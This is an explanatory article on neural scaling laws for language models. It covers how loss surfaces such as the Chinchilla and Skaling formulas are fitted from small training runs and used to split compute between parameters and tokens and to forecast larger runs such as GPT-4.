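# Using scaling laws to forecast capability gains and choose between architectures

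## What a scaling curve measures

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's error to the resources used to train it. To find one, researchers train a series of models with the same recipe, each larger than the last (a scaling ladder), plot each model's error against its size, its training data or the amount of arithmetic used to train it, and fit a curve through the points. The curve is usually a power law, meaning that each time the resource grows by a fixed factor, the error, or the part of it that training can remove, shrinks by a fixed fraction. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) reviews more than fifty such studies, most of them on language models, the text-predicting networks behind today's chatbots.

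Developers of language models use scaling curves to decide how much to spend on a training run and which design to train. A curve gives the error they can expect from, for example, ten times the budget. Two designs that perform equally well when small may differ at full size, and comparing their curves is a way to find out before paying for a full-size run.

Developers can rarely try both designs at full size, because each trial would use as much compute as the real run. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) explains that a developer usually knows in advance how many chips are available and for how long, and can typically train the largest model only once. The same limit applies to choosing settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models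 with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) notes that searching for the best settings again at every size is prohibitively expensive, so developers need rules that carry over from small models to large ones. Small runs use far less compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast for GPT-4 based on runs that each used at most a ten-thousandth of the final compute, so a hundred of them would add at most one percent.

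### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted about 1.4 tokens per word in their collection of web pages. Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

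The loss measures how well a model predicts the next token. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, in units called nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, one tenth gives 2.30, and one gives zero. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text kept out of training, and most scaling curves plot this average on the vertical axis. An average of 2 nats is the loss a model would have if it gave the correct token a probability of about 13.5 percent every time.

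The resources on the horizontal axis are parameters, tokens and compute. Parameters, written N, are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens, written D, are the pieces of text that the model processes in training. Training compute, written C, is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, and one such operation is a FLOP. A rule of thumb ties the three together:

C = 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues derive the rule by counting operations. To predict one token, the model uses each of its N parameters in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error and takes about twice as many operations. The total is 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens. The table applies the rule to three well-known models, using sizes and token counts from Hoffmann and colleagues.

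| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter | 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

Gopher and Chinchilla, both built at DeepMind, had the same compute budget and divided it very differently, which is why compute alone does not fix a model's loss. A curve of loss against compute assumes a sensible division at every point. (How to find that division, with a law in model size and data together, is a matter of fitting.)

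The 6ND rule is approximate. Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's actual compute at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, which makes the rule's estimate an eighth too low. Kaplan and colleagues left out computation that grows with the length of the text the model handles at once, which they judged small for their own models, and such omissions probably explain much of the shortfall. Researchers also count N differently. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, because the trends were cleaner without it, while Ferbach and colleagues include it when they set the number of training tokens. These errors matter little over a range of a thousandfold or more if every point on a curve uses the same convention, but they matter a good deal when comparing two designs that use different amounts of compute per parameter.

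### Two designs: the LSTM and the Transformer

A model that can use more of the earlier text can in principle predict the next token better. Entropy is the uncertainty about the next token that remains even for a perfect predictor, and conditioning on more of the past never raises it. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) starts from this fact and assumes that entropy falls as a power law with the length of the text. Architectures differ in how they access that text.

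*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the LSTM, a recurrent network that processes text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory from each step to the next. At every step, learned gates control how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new token to add and how much of the result to pass on. Because the network updates its memory by adding to it, the error signal used in training can travel back over many steps without fading away, as it often does in simpler recurrent networks. The fixed memory size keeps the computation per token constant as the text grows, but a detail from five hundred tokens ago must persist through five hundred updates in a limited space. According to *xLSTM* (2024), which proposes a modernised version, limited storage also hurts the LSTM's predictions of rare tokens, and step-by-step processing prevents the parallel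 computation on which large training runs depend.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation. The Transformer has no running memory, and its central operation is attention. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a similar list, called a key, for every earlier token. It then takes a weighted sum of a third set of lists, the values, which carry the content of those earlier tokens, with better matches getting larger weights. A small network processes the result, and these steps repeat over many layers. The model can therefore reach any earlier token in one step, however far back it is. During training, the calculations for all positions can run at the same time. However, each token must be compared with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the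 square of the text's length.

Vaswani and colleagues compare recurrent and attention layers by path length, the number of operations a signal must pass through to get from one token to another. In a recurrent layer, path length grows in proportion to the distance between the tokens, while in an attention layer it is constant. Long paths make connections between distant tokens harder to learn. Kaplan and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation, since their LSTMs matched Transformers on tokens near the start of a text but fell behind on later ones.

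### The one-variable law

For a single design, with compute divided sensibly between parameters and tokens, the usual formula for the loss is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

E is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how much compute is used. The second term is the reducible loss. A sets its overall level, and the scaling exponent a sets how fast it falls as compute increases. If a is 0.30, using ten times as much compute halves the reducible loss, because 10^−0.30 is almost exactly one half.

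Taking logarithms after subtracting E gives

log(L − E) = log A − a·log C

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −a. Nothing similar happens without the subtraction, since the logarithm of a sum does not split into separate terms. An invented example makes the difference plain. Suppose that E is 1.5 nats, that the smallest run has a loss of 3.0, and that a is 0.30.

| Compute, relative to the smallest run | Loss L | Reducible loss L − E | Fall in L from the row above |
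|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.50 | – |
| 10 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 100 | 1.88 | 0.38 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 1.69 | 0.19 | 10% |

The reducible loss halves in each row, so it plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. The total loss falls by a smaller fraction each time, so its curve flattens towards 1.5. Extending a straight line through the total losses of the first two runs would give a forecast of 1.27 for the thousandfold run, which no model could reach because it is below the floor.

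Even a perfect model would be unsure whether the next word is "big" or "large", because text is not fully predictable, so Hoffmann and colleagues treat the floor, E, as the entropy of natural text. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues interpret the reducible part of the loss as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones, assuming that an unlimited Transformer could match the data exactly. In practice, E is a fitted number that also absorbs whatever else the fit cannot explain.

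The floor is hard to estimate for language. Henighan and colleagues fitted floors for images, video and mathematics problems, but could get no meaningful estimate for text, even with the largest language models of 2020. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted language without a floor, with an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. With that exponent, doubling the compute lowers the total loss by about 3.4 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times more compute. They saw no flattening in the data, though they noted that it must come eventually because the entropy of language is above zero. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from the losses of published models to a working value for the floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text. The best released model in the comparison, Kimi-K2-Base, has a loss of 0.638. If the estimate is right, only about 7 percent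 of that model's loss on this text is still reducible, but a modest error in the extrapolated floor would change that share a great deal.

Further progress can still matter when only a small share of the loss remains to be removed. Kaplan and colleagues imagine appending a string of random tokens to every test text. No model can predict these tokens, so every model's loss rises by the same constant, and each improvement becomes a smaller percentage of the loss even though the models are as good as before. The distance above the floor is therefore more informative than the percentage improvement.

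### Where the curves came from

Theorists had long predicted that error should fall as a power of the amount of training data. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, 2017) tested this on real applications in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The group trained on subsets of each dataset, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the best model at each size, using roughly fifty years of GPU time. Power laws appeared in all four areas, with exponents below the theoretical values of 0.5 or 1. Language modelling had the smallest, at 0.06 to 0.09. The paper also sketched the full curve, in which the model at first has too little data to do better than guessing, then error follows the power law, and finally it levels off at the irreducible error.

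Hestness and colleagues found that a better design lowered the curve without making it steeper. On word prediction, LSTMs and a rather different recurrent network, the recurrent highway network, both had an exponent of 0.0656. If that held in general, the winner of a small test would also win at full size, and they proposed exploring designs on small datasets. But they warned that a badly configured model can do no better than guessing on a dataset that is large enough for other models to learn from.

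The slopes may not always agree. Ferbach and colleagues compared optimizers (the procedures that adjust the parameters) on Transformers of up to 2.6 billion parameters. Some alternatives to the standard method lost part of their advantage as the models grew, while the advantage of their own optimizer grew to a compute saving of about 40 percent. When slopes differ, the curves can cross, and a small test then favors the option that does worse at larger scale.

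Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, applied the method to Transformer language models in 2020. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and they fitted separate power laws for parameters, tokens and compute. Hestness and colleagues had mainly plotted error against data, but Kaplan and colleagues also plotted performance against compute, which made the curves useful for planning training runs.

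### Low loss and useful ability

A scaling curve can forecast loss, but a developer also wants to know what the finished model will be able to do, for example, whether it will write working programs or answer medical questions correctly. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a drop of a few hundredths of a nat doesn't obviously translate into such abilities. Kaplan and colleagues raised this difficulty and compared it to economic growth, where the particular inventions behind the growth can't be inferred from the smooth total.

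A model's capabilities can improve more than its loss curve suggests. Henighan and colleagues retrained image-generation models to classify images, and classification kept improving with model size along a power law even where the generative loss had almost stopped falling. The last small reductions in generative loss evidently reflected learning that was useful for classification.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that average loss follows a smooth curve as models grow, but performance on a single task may rise steadily, level off or decline. One reason they suggest is that averaging loses information, since two models can have the same mean loss but quite differently distributed errors across tokens.

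For GPT-4, OpenAI fitted one curve to the loss and another to the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Both forecasts were close, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems. Other abilities remained hard to predict. For example, accuracy on a task called Hindsight Neglect had dropped as earlier models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

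## How a scaling law is fitted from small training runs

The one-variable law assumes that compute is already divided well between parameters and tokens. To find the best division, researchers fit a loss surface, a formula L(N, D) that predicts loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. They train many small models with the same recipe, tuning the settings that need to change with size, and fit the formula's constants to the models' final losses. They keep the largest runs out of the fit and use them to test the formula.

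Published accounts often leave out some of these steps. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 scaling papers and found that 28 describe how they fitted their curves and 19 supply the code. Most papers that report the number of runs used fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 trained a model with more than two billion parameters.

### The recipe and the runs

The recipe is everything that stays fixed while the models grow, such as the mix of text, the tokenizer, the optimizer and the rule for making a network bigger. If it changed partway up the scaling ladder, the effect of the change would show up in the fit as an effect of size. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, trained every model on the same blend of 60 percent web text, 30 percent code and 10 percent mathematics, and made the networks wider and deeper together, from 7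 layers to 34. The exact shape seems to matter little, since Kaplan and colleagues found that a wide 6-layer network came within 3 percent of the loss of a narrower 48-layer one, though 3 percent is as large as many of the prediction errors that these studies try to remove.

The simplest layout is a grid, in which each model size gets several token budgets. Most of a grid's compute goes to the largest models trained on the most tokens. An IsoFLOP sweep fixes the compute and varies the model size, so a larger model gets proportionally fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues ran sweeps at nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, with models of up to 16 billion parameters.

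Each run also needs a learning-rate schedule that fits its length. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which lets the model settle. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the final loss was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25 percent longer than the run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they were. This is one reason their advice on dividing compute proved wrong.

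A newer learning-rate schedule takes roughly half the compute of training a separate model for each token budget. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained six model sizes, from 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens. They held the learning rate constant for most of a run. For each token budget they wanted to measure, they copied the model after four-fifths of that budget and lowered the copy's learning rate over the remaining fifth. One long run therefore produced a finished model for each budget.

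### Learning rate and batch size at each size

The best learning rate and batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each update) change with scale. If a researcher tunes both on the smallest model and keeps them for the rest, the larger models do worse than they should, and the fitted curve flattens because of poor tuning rather than size.

Ajroldi and colleagues tuned learning rate and batch size together for every combination of model size and token budget. For each combination, they tried at least 15 pairs of settings, with learning rates from 0.00025 to 0.004 and batches of 16 to 1,024 sequences. Because single measurements are noisy, they fitted a quadratic function to the losses and took its lowest point as the best pair of settings. They then fitted power laws to these best settings, leaving out the 1.7-billion-parameter model. On that model, the predicted learning rates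 differed from its own smoothed optimum by 28 percent on average, and the predicted batch sizes by 10 percent. These errors are small compared with the factor of two between neighbouring values in the search.

Published rules differ a good deal. Ajroldi and colleagues compare theirs with several others, including StepLaw (Houyi Li and others, 2025) and a rule by Tomer Porian and others. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the exponents, give the new learning rate as a fraction of the old one.

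| Rule | Learning rate is proportional to | Batch size is proportional to | Model 10 times larger, same tokens | Model and tokens both 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepLaw | N^−0.71 · D^0.31 | D^0.57 | 19% | 39% |
| Porian and others | N^−0.36 | N^0.70 | 44% | 44% |
| OpenEuroLLM | N^−0.42 · D^0.09 | N^0.15 · D^0.46 | 38% | 47% |

The rules nearly agree on the learning rate when model and data grow together, which is how developers usually scale. They disagree when only the model grows, where StepLaw gives half the learning rate of the OpenEuroLLM rule. A grid contains many runs in which model size and data are out of proportion, so a rule borrowed from another laboratory may work well in the middle of the grid and badly at its corners. Videau and colleagues used StepLaw's method but re-estimated its constants for their own models, and their fitted batch size depended on the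 model's compute per token but not on the token budget.

The best learning rate and batch size also depend on each other. Ajroldi and colleagues found that at a fixed batch size the best learning rate falls as the token budget D grows, while the table shows it rising slightly with D. They suggest that longer runs favor larger batches, which favor larger learning rates. For Adam, the most common family of optimizers, *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes a best learning rate that grows with the square root of the batch size while batches are small and falls once they pass a certain size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) includes the batch size in the loss formula by splitting D into the number of updates and the batch size.

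The OpenEuroLLM group used about 79 percent of its compute to lower the learning rate for the split-off copies. It found that skipping this stage and comparing models while the rate was still constant would pick the wrong settings, because the best learning rate was up to four times higher after the stage than before it.

*On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) challenges even the power-law shape of these rules. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on an 80-billion-parameter model, describes rules fitted on models of about 5 and 10 billion parameters. The predicted best learning rate changed substantially with the text used to measure the loss, and the fitted rule depended on the choice of formula. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) avoid a separate tuning rule by making the learning rate an input to the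 loss formula, alongside N and D. Their formula lets the loss rise again when the learning rate is too high. It extrapolated better than the simpler formulas they compared it with, but it has many more constants to fit.

### Three formulas for the loss surface

After measuring the final losses, the researcher has to choose a formula to fit to them. Kaplan and colleagues, Hoffmann and colleagues, and Videau and colleagues each proposed one, and all three can be written with the same symbols.

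| Name | Formula | Floor | Does extra data help a large model more than a small one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | L = (A/N^α + B/D)^k | None | Yes |
| Chinchilla | L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β | E | No, the gain is the same |
| Skaling | L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k | E | Yes, if k is below 1 |

Kaplan and colleagues fitted α at about 0.74 and k at about 0.10. They wanted a formula that would still hold if a new vocabulary multiplied every loss by the same factor, and that would reduce to a law in N alone with unlimited data and a law in D alone with an unlimited model. They based the plain 1/D in the data term on an argument about how overfitting shrinks as a dataset grows, and they admitted that this choice had weaker support. Their D is the size of a fixed dataset on which they trained until the loss on held-out text stopped improving.

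In the Chinchilla formula, which takes its name from Hoffmann and colleagues' model, D is the number of tokens the model processes, nearly all of them only once. The formula adds two sources of error to the floor E. A/N^α is the extra loss because the model has only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss because training stops after D tokens. According to Caballero and colleagues, Rosenfeld and others had used a sum of this kind in 2019. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit was

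L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Theory for simpler cases suggests exponents of one half, so both resources reduce the loss more slowly than the theory would predict.

The sum assumes that model size and data affect the loss independently. With these constants, increasing the training data from 20 billion to 200 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.25 nats, whether the model has a hundred million parameters or a hundred billion. That is hard to believe, since a very small model should lack the capacity to make full use of the extra text.

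Skaling removes the assumption by raising the sum of the two terms to a power k. Suppose, for illustration, that k = 0.5 and more data cuts the data term from 0.10 to 0.01. In a small model whose size term is 0.15, the reducible loss falls from √0.25 to √0.16, or by 0.10. In a larger model whose size term is 0.03, it falls from √0.13 to √0.04, or by 0.16. The formula becomes Chinchilla's when k = 1, and Kaplan's when E = 0 and β = 1. Kaplan and colleagues had mentioned a version with a free data exponent in a footnote before choosing the simpler one. Busbridge and others had also used the full Skaling formula in 2025, in a law for training small models on the outputs of larger ones.

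### Fitting the constants and testing the result

Ajroldi and colleagues measured the final loss on 838 million held-out tokens, and for each model size and token budget they kept the lowest loss that any setting reached. Hoffmann and colleagues used the smoothed training loss instead, which is a fair substitute when almost every token is new to the model.

A computer then searches for the constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of the predicted and measured loss, so that a given percentage error counts the same whether the loss is high or low. They used a Huber penalty, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a few failed runs have little effect on the fitted curve. They started from a grid of 4,500 initial guesses, because the search can get stuck at constants that no small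 change improves.

The constants are hard to fit because different values can match the data almost equally well. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that even on noise-free data from a Chinchilla-type surface, large changes in A and B barely affected the quality of the fit. Their method computes the best E, A and B for any given α and β by ordinary linear least squares. Searching over only the two exponents makes the fitting far more stable.

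If the search sets the floor, E, slightly too high, the other constants shift to compensate. Videau and colleagues tried a method that avoids this problem. They paired runs in which one had more parameters, more data and a lower loss than the other, and fitted the difference between the two losses. E appears in both losses, so it cancels, and they recovered it afterwards from the losses themselves.

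A formula can fit small runs well and still forecast larger ones poorly. On the two grids in the *Skaling* study, the Chinchilla formula explained more than 99 percent of the variation among held-out runs within the fitted range, but its errors on larger runs were several times those of Skaling. Developers want to forecast larger runs, so the test set should contain the biggest models and the longest token budgets. Li and colleagues point out that there is no agreed rule for how far a tested formula can be extrapolated beyond those runs.

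### The best number of tokens per parameter

A fitted surface also answers the question of how to divide a budget. For the Chinchilla formula, the derivation takes a few lines. With compute fixed at C = 6ND, a model with N parameters can train on D = C/(6N) tokens. Putting this into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

The size term falls as N grows and the data term rises. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel, so the derivative with respect to N is zero there. Multiplying that condition by N gives

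α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

At this point, one percent more parameters and one percent more tokens would lower the loss by the same amount. Solving for the ratio gives

D/N = (βB/αA)^(2/(α+β)) · (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the second factor is 1 and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget. This ratio rises with compute if α is larger and falls if β is larger. Substituting the best N and D into the loss formula gives the one-variable law again, with scaling exponent αβ/(α+β). With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the exponent is 0.15, so ten times the compute removes about 30 percent of the reducible loss.

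The best ratio of tokens to parameters is much less certain than the loss. At Gopher's budget, the constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues give a model of about 32 billion parameters and 93 tokens per parameter. They report an optimum of 40 billion parameters from the same fit, or about 60 tokens per parameter, and the gap probably comes from rounding the constants. A different method, which used the lowest loss among their runs at each level of compute, gave 67 billion parameters and about 22 tokens per parameter, close to the 20 they used to train Chinchilla. They reported an uncertainty range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of model size, which is far too narrow given these differences. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) re-examined the fit on a partial reconstruction of the data and, according to Li and colleagues, could not recover the original constants. Videau and colleagues nonetheless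 read it as confirming roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

An IsoFLOP sweep finds the best ratio of training tokens to parameters without fitting the whole loss surface. The researcher trains models of different sizes with the same compute budget and plots their losses against the logarithm of model size. The losses form a U-shaped curve because models that are too small lack capacity and models that are too large get too little text. The researcher fits a parabola and takes its lowest point as the best size for that budget. Repeating this at several budgets and extending a straight line through the best sizes on logarithmic axes gives the best size for a larger budget. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grew as C^0.49 and the best token count as C^0.51, where C is the compute budget, so the two grew at nearly the same rate.

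Czech and colleagues found that fitting a parabola introduces its own errors. When α and β differ, the valley is steeper on one side, and the bottom of the parabola misses the true minimum by the same factor at every budget, so the line has the right slope but the wrong height. If the tested sizes also drift away from the middle of the valley as budgets grow, the slope is wrong too. Czech and colleagues refitted the published sweeps for Llama 3, Meta's open model family, and extrapolated to the compute of the largest model, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The parabola method gave a token count about 60 percent higher than a direct fit of the surface. Valleys are flat near the bottom, so training on that many tokens would waste only 6.5 percent of the compute, or about $1.4 million. The direct fit is itself an estimate, but the two methods nearly agreed once the researchers removed the off-center and weakly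 curved sweeps.

### What the Skaling study found

Videau and colleagues tested the formulas on two grids of training runs. The Farseer grid, from an earlier study, has 404 runs with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. SK-Grid, which the team trained itself, has 134 runs with 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters and up to 316 billion tokens.

They first checked whether size and data interact at all, without assuming any of the three formulas. The check uses the mixed derivative, which measures how the benefit of adding parameters changes as the token budget grows. It is exactly zero for any formula that simply adds a size term and a data term. To estimate it on the Farseer grid, they fitted a small polynomial to the runs around each point and took the coefficient of the term that combines N and D. The estimate was nonzero across the whole grid and mostly negative,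 so in most of the grid, increasing both resources lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. The interaction is weak enough that the Chinchilla formula fits well in the middle of the grid, but its errors grow towards the corners, where a model has far too much or too little data. These estimates depend on how many neighbouring runs go into each polynomial, but Ajroldi and colleagues found the same pattern of errors on their own runs. As data grew, the Chinchilla formula's errors went in opposite directions for small and large models.

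The hardest test used extra runs at larger scales. Farseer had seven, with 2.3 to 25 billion parameters, and SK-Grid had three, with 5.8 to 10.8 billion. The table gives the average error on these runs as a percentage of the loss.

| Formula and fitting method | Farseer, full grid | Farseer, L-shape | SK-Grid, full grid | SK-Grid, L-shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2.46 | 9.82 | 5.17 | 14.63 |
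| Chinchilla, fitted to pairs of runs | 0.79 | 7.84 | 3.67 | 13.07 |
| Skaling | 2.31 | 1.51 | 0.70 | 1.15 |

On SK-Grid, Skaling cut the error on the full grid from 5.17 to 0.70 percent. For a loss of 2 nats, that reduces the error from 0.10 to 0.014 nats. On Farseer the error fell only from 2.46 to 2.31 percent, which is within the variation between repeated fits. The simpler formula had the lowest error on Farseer, 0.79 percent, when it was fitted to pairs of runs, so much of its error on that grid came from a badly estimated floor rather than the missing interaction. Comparisons based on three and seven runs are also weak evidence. Skaling's advantage was more consistent on held-out runs that went beyond the fitted ones in only one direction. For larger models, its error was 0.47 percent against the simpler formula's 1.48 on Farseer, and 0.39 against 0.83 on SK-Grid.

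The strength of the interaction varies between datasets. Fits to the two main grids gave k between 0.31 and 0.45. Fits to a set of models trained on code and to Hoffmann and colleagues' original runs gave k between 0.77 and 0.90, and on these Skaling was about as accurate as the Chinchilla formula. Videau and colleagues think tuning explains part of this variation, because poorly chosen learning rates and batch sizes can hide an interaction or shift the apparent best ratio.

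The OpenEuroLLM runs provide an independent test. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted k at 0.41, and on the 1.7-billion-parameter model they left out of the fit, Skaling's typical error was 0.0056 nats, against 0.0174 for the Chinchilla formula. That model is less than twice the size of the next largest, and all the runs used the same random seed and data order, so the test provides little evidence about long extrapolations. The fitted floor also changed, from 1.42 nats to 1.03. A lower k makes the reducible loss shrink more slowly, and a lower floor can offset this within the range of the data, so two formulas can fit the same small runs and still predict different losses for very large ones.

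Skaling also allows a layout that needs less compute. The L-shaped grid in the table contains the smallest models at every token budget and all the model sizes at the smallest token budgets. Varying the data for a small model shows how fast the data term falls, and varying the model size on little data shows how fast the size term falls. The L-shaped grid used about a tenth of the compute of the full Farseer grid and about a fifth of the compute of the full SK-Grid. Skaling's errors stayed low, while the Chinchilla formula, which relies on an assumption about how the two edges combine, had errors of 10 to 15 percent on the largest runs.

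Developers who always scale at the same number of tokens per parameter can fit a simpler, one-variable law to runs at that ratio alone. Videau and colleagues compared this law with the full surfaces on the 112 runs that used the most compute in their Farseer test. Near the best ratio, the simple law had an error of 0.77 percent, compared with 0.88 percent for Skaling and 3.47 percent for the Chinchilla formula. Across all ratios, Skaling had the lower error, at 0.60 percent against 0.99 percent for the simple law. The simple law also can't be used to check whether the chosen ratio is the right one.

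Skaling gives the same formula as Chinchilla for the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Raising the sum to a positive power and adding a floor changes the predicted losses, but not which division of a compute budget gives the lowest loss. The fitted constants in the formula do differ. On Farseer, the Chinchilla fit has α slightly above β, so the best number of tokens per parameter rises slowly with compute. In the Skaling fit, β is larger than α, so the ratio falls. Videau and colleagues also located the lowest-loss division directly from the slopes of the measured losses, without either formula, and found that the ratio fell with compute.

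Videau and colleagues describe the two fits as a hundredfold apart at frontier compute, but the gap in their worked figures is roughly ten to twenty times. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the Chinchilla fit gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while Skaling and the direct estimates give between 20 and 40. Both fits extrapolate to nearly 5,000 times the compute of the largest run in the grid. The direction of the trend isn't settled either. On SK-Grid, Skaling's α is larger than its β, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute.

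## Predicting the loss of a larger training run

A developer who has fitted a floor E and an exponent a can forecast the loss of a bigger run from one existing run. If the existing run has loss L, a run with k times the compute should have the loss

L(kC) = E + (L − E)·k^(−a)

The constant A cancels because it multiplies the reducible loss of both runs. The formula holds only if both runs follow the same recipe and divide their compute well between model size and tokens.

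### What a larger budget buys

Suppose the existing run has a loss of 2.5 nats, the floor is 1.9 and the exponent is 0.1. The reducible loss is then 0.6. Ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79, so the reducible loss falls to 0.48 and the total loss to 2.38. Halving the reducible loss takes about 1,000 times the compute, because (2¹⁰)^−0.1 is one half.

These answers depend heavily on the exponent. The table compares 0.1 with 0.154, the exponent from Hoffmann and colleagues' constants.

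| Compute, relative to the existing run | Loss if a = 0.1 | Loss if a = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 2.38 | 2.32 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 | 2.20 | 2.11 |

With the larger exponent, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute, and a hundredfold increase in compute reaches a loss that would take a thousandfold increase with the smaller exponent. A developer who used the wrong exponent would misestimate the compute needed to reach that loss by a factor of ten.

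The floor matters too, especially for models that are already close to it. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models, which haven't yet been trained further to follow instructions or reason. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, in the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and the next range to watch is 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI measured these losses on its own held-out text, so they aren't comparable with the 2.5 above. With an exponent of 0.1, getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take 9 times the compute if the floor for that text were 0.4, 23 times if it were 0.5, and about 300 times if it were 0.6. These floors are guesses, and OpenAI can also lower the loss with better algorithms and data, so it may need much less compute than these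 estimates.

### Converting an error in loss into compute

An error of 0.2 percent in a loss forecast sounds tiny, but loss changes so slowly with compute that the percentage is misleading. It is more useful to ask how much extra compute would have changed the loss by the same amount. Differentiating L = E + A·C^(−a) with respect to ln C gives

dL/d ln C = −a·(L − E)

so a small error ΔL in the loss is equivalent to a change in compute of

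Δ ln C = ΔL / (a·(L − E))

For small errors, Δ ln C is close to the fractional change in compute. In the example with a loss of 2.5, an error of 0.2 percent is 0.005 nats and a·(L − E) is 0.06, so Δ ln C is 0.083. The forecast is off by as much as if the developer had miscounted the compute by about 8 percent. An error of 1 percent gives 0.42, which is too large to read directly as a percentage and corresponds to a factor of e^0.42, or about 1.5, in compute. With an exponent of 0.154, the same two errors correspond to about 5 percent and a factor of 1.3.

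The conversion from loss error to compute also changes with scale. With ten times the compute, the reducible loss in the example is only 0.48, and a 0.2 percent error in the loss corresponds to a 10 percent difference in compute.

Developers can use the same conversion to decide whether to delay a run in order to prepare it better. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes such a choice at Marin, a project that trains language models in public. The team had 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and a December deadline, which left about 80 days for training. Every week it asked whether to launch or to spend another week raising the share of the chips' theoretical speed that training used. Starting a week late leaves 73 days, so the delay increases the total compute only if it raises that share by more than about 10 percent. With no improvement, the delay would reduce the compute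 by about 9 percent, which would raise the loss in the example by 0.0055 nats, or about 0.2 percent.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI published forecasts of this kind for GPT-4 in 2023. It had developed training methods that behave predictably across scales, and it used small runs to check this.

To predict GPT-4's final loss, OpenAI fitted the one-variable law, including a floor, to models trained by the same methods with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using the run's partial results. It measured loss on its own codebase, which was large and absent from the training data. OpenAI chose loss because it is less noisy than other measures when compute varies widely. GPT-4's final loss fell on the fitted curve. OpenAI showed the match in a graph that scales compute so that GPT-4's equals 1, and it withheld the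 model's size and actual training compute. Outsiders therefore cannot convert any remaining error in the predicted loss into an equivalent error in compute, as they can for a forecast with a stated error.

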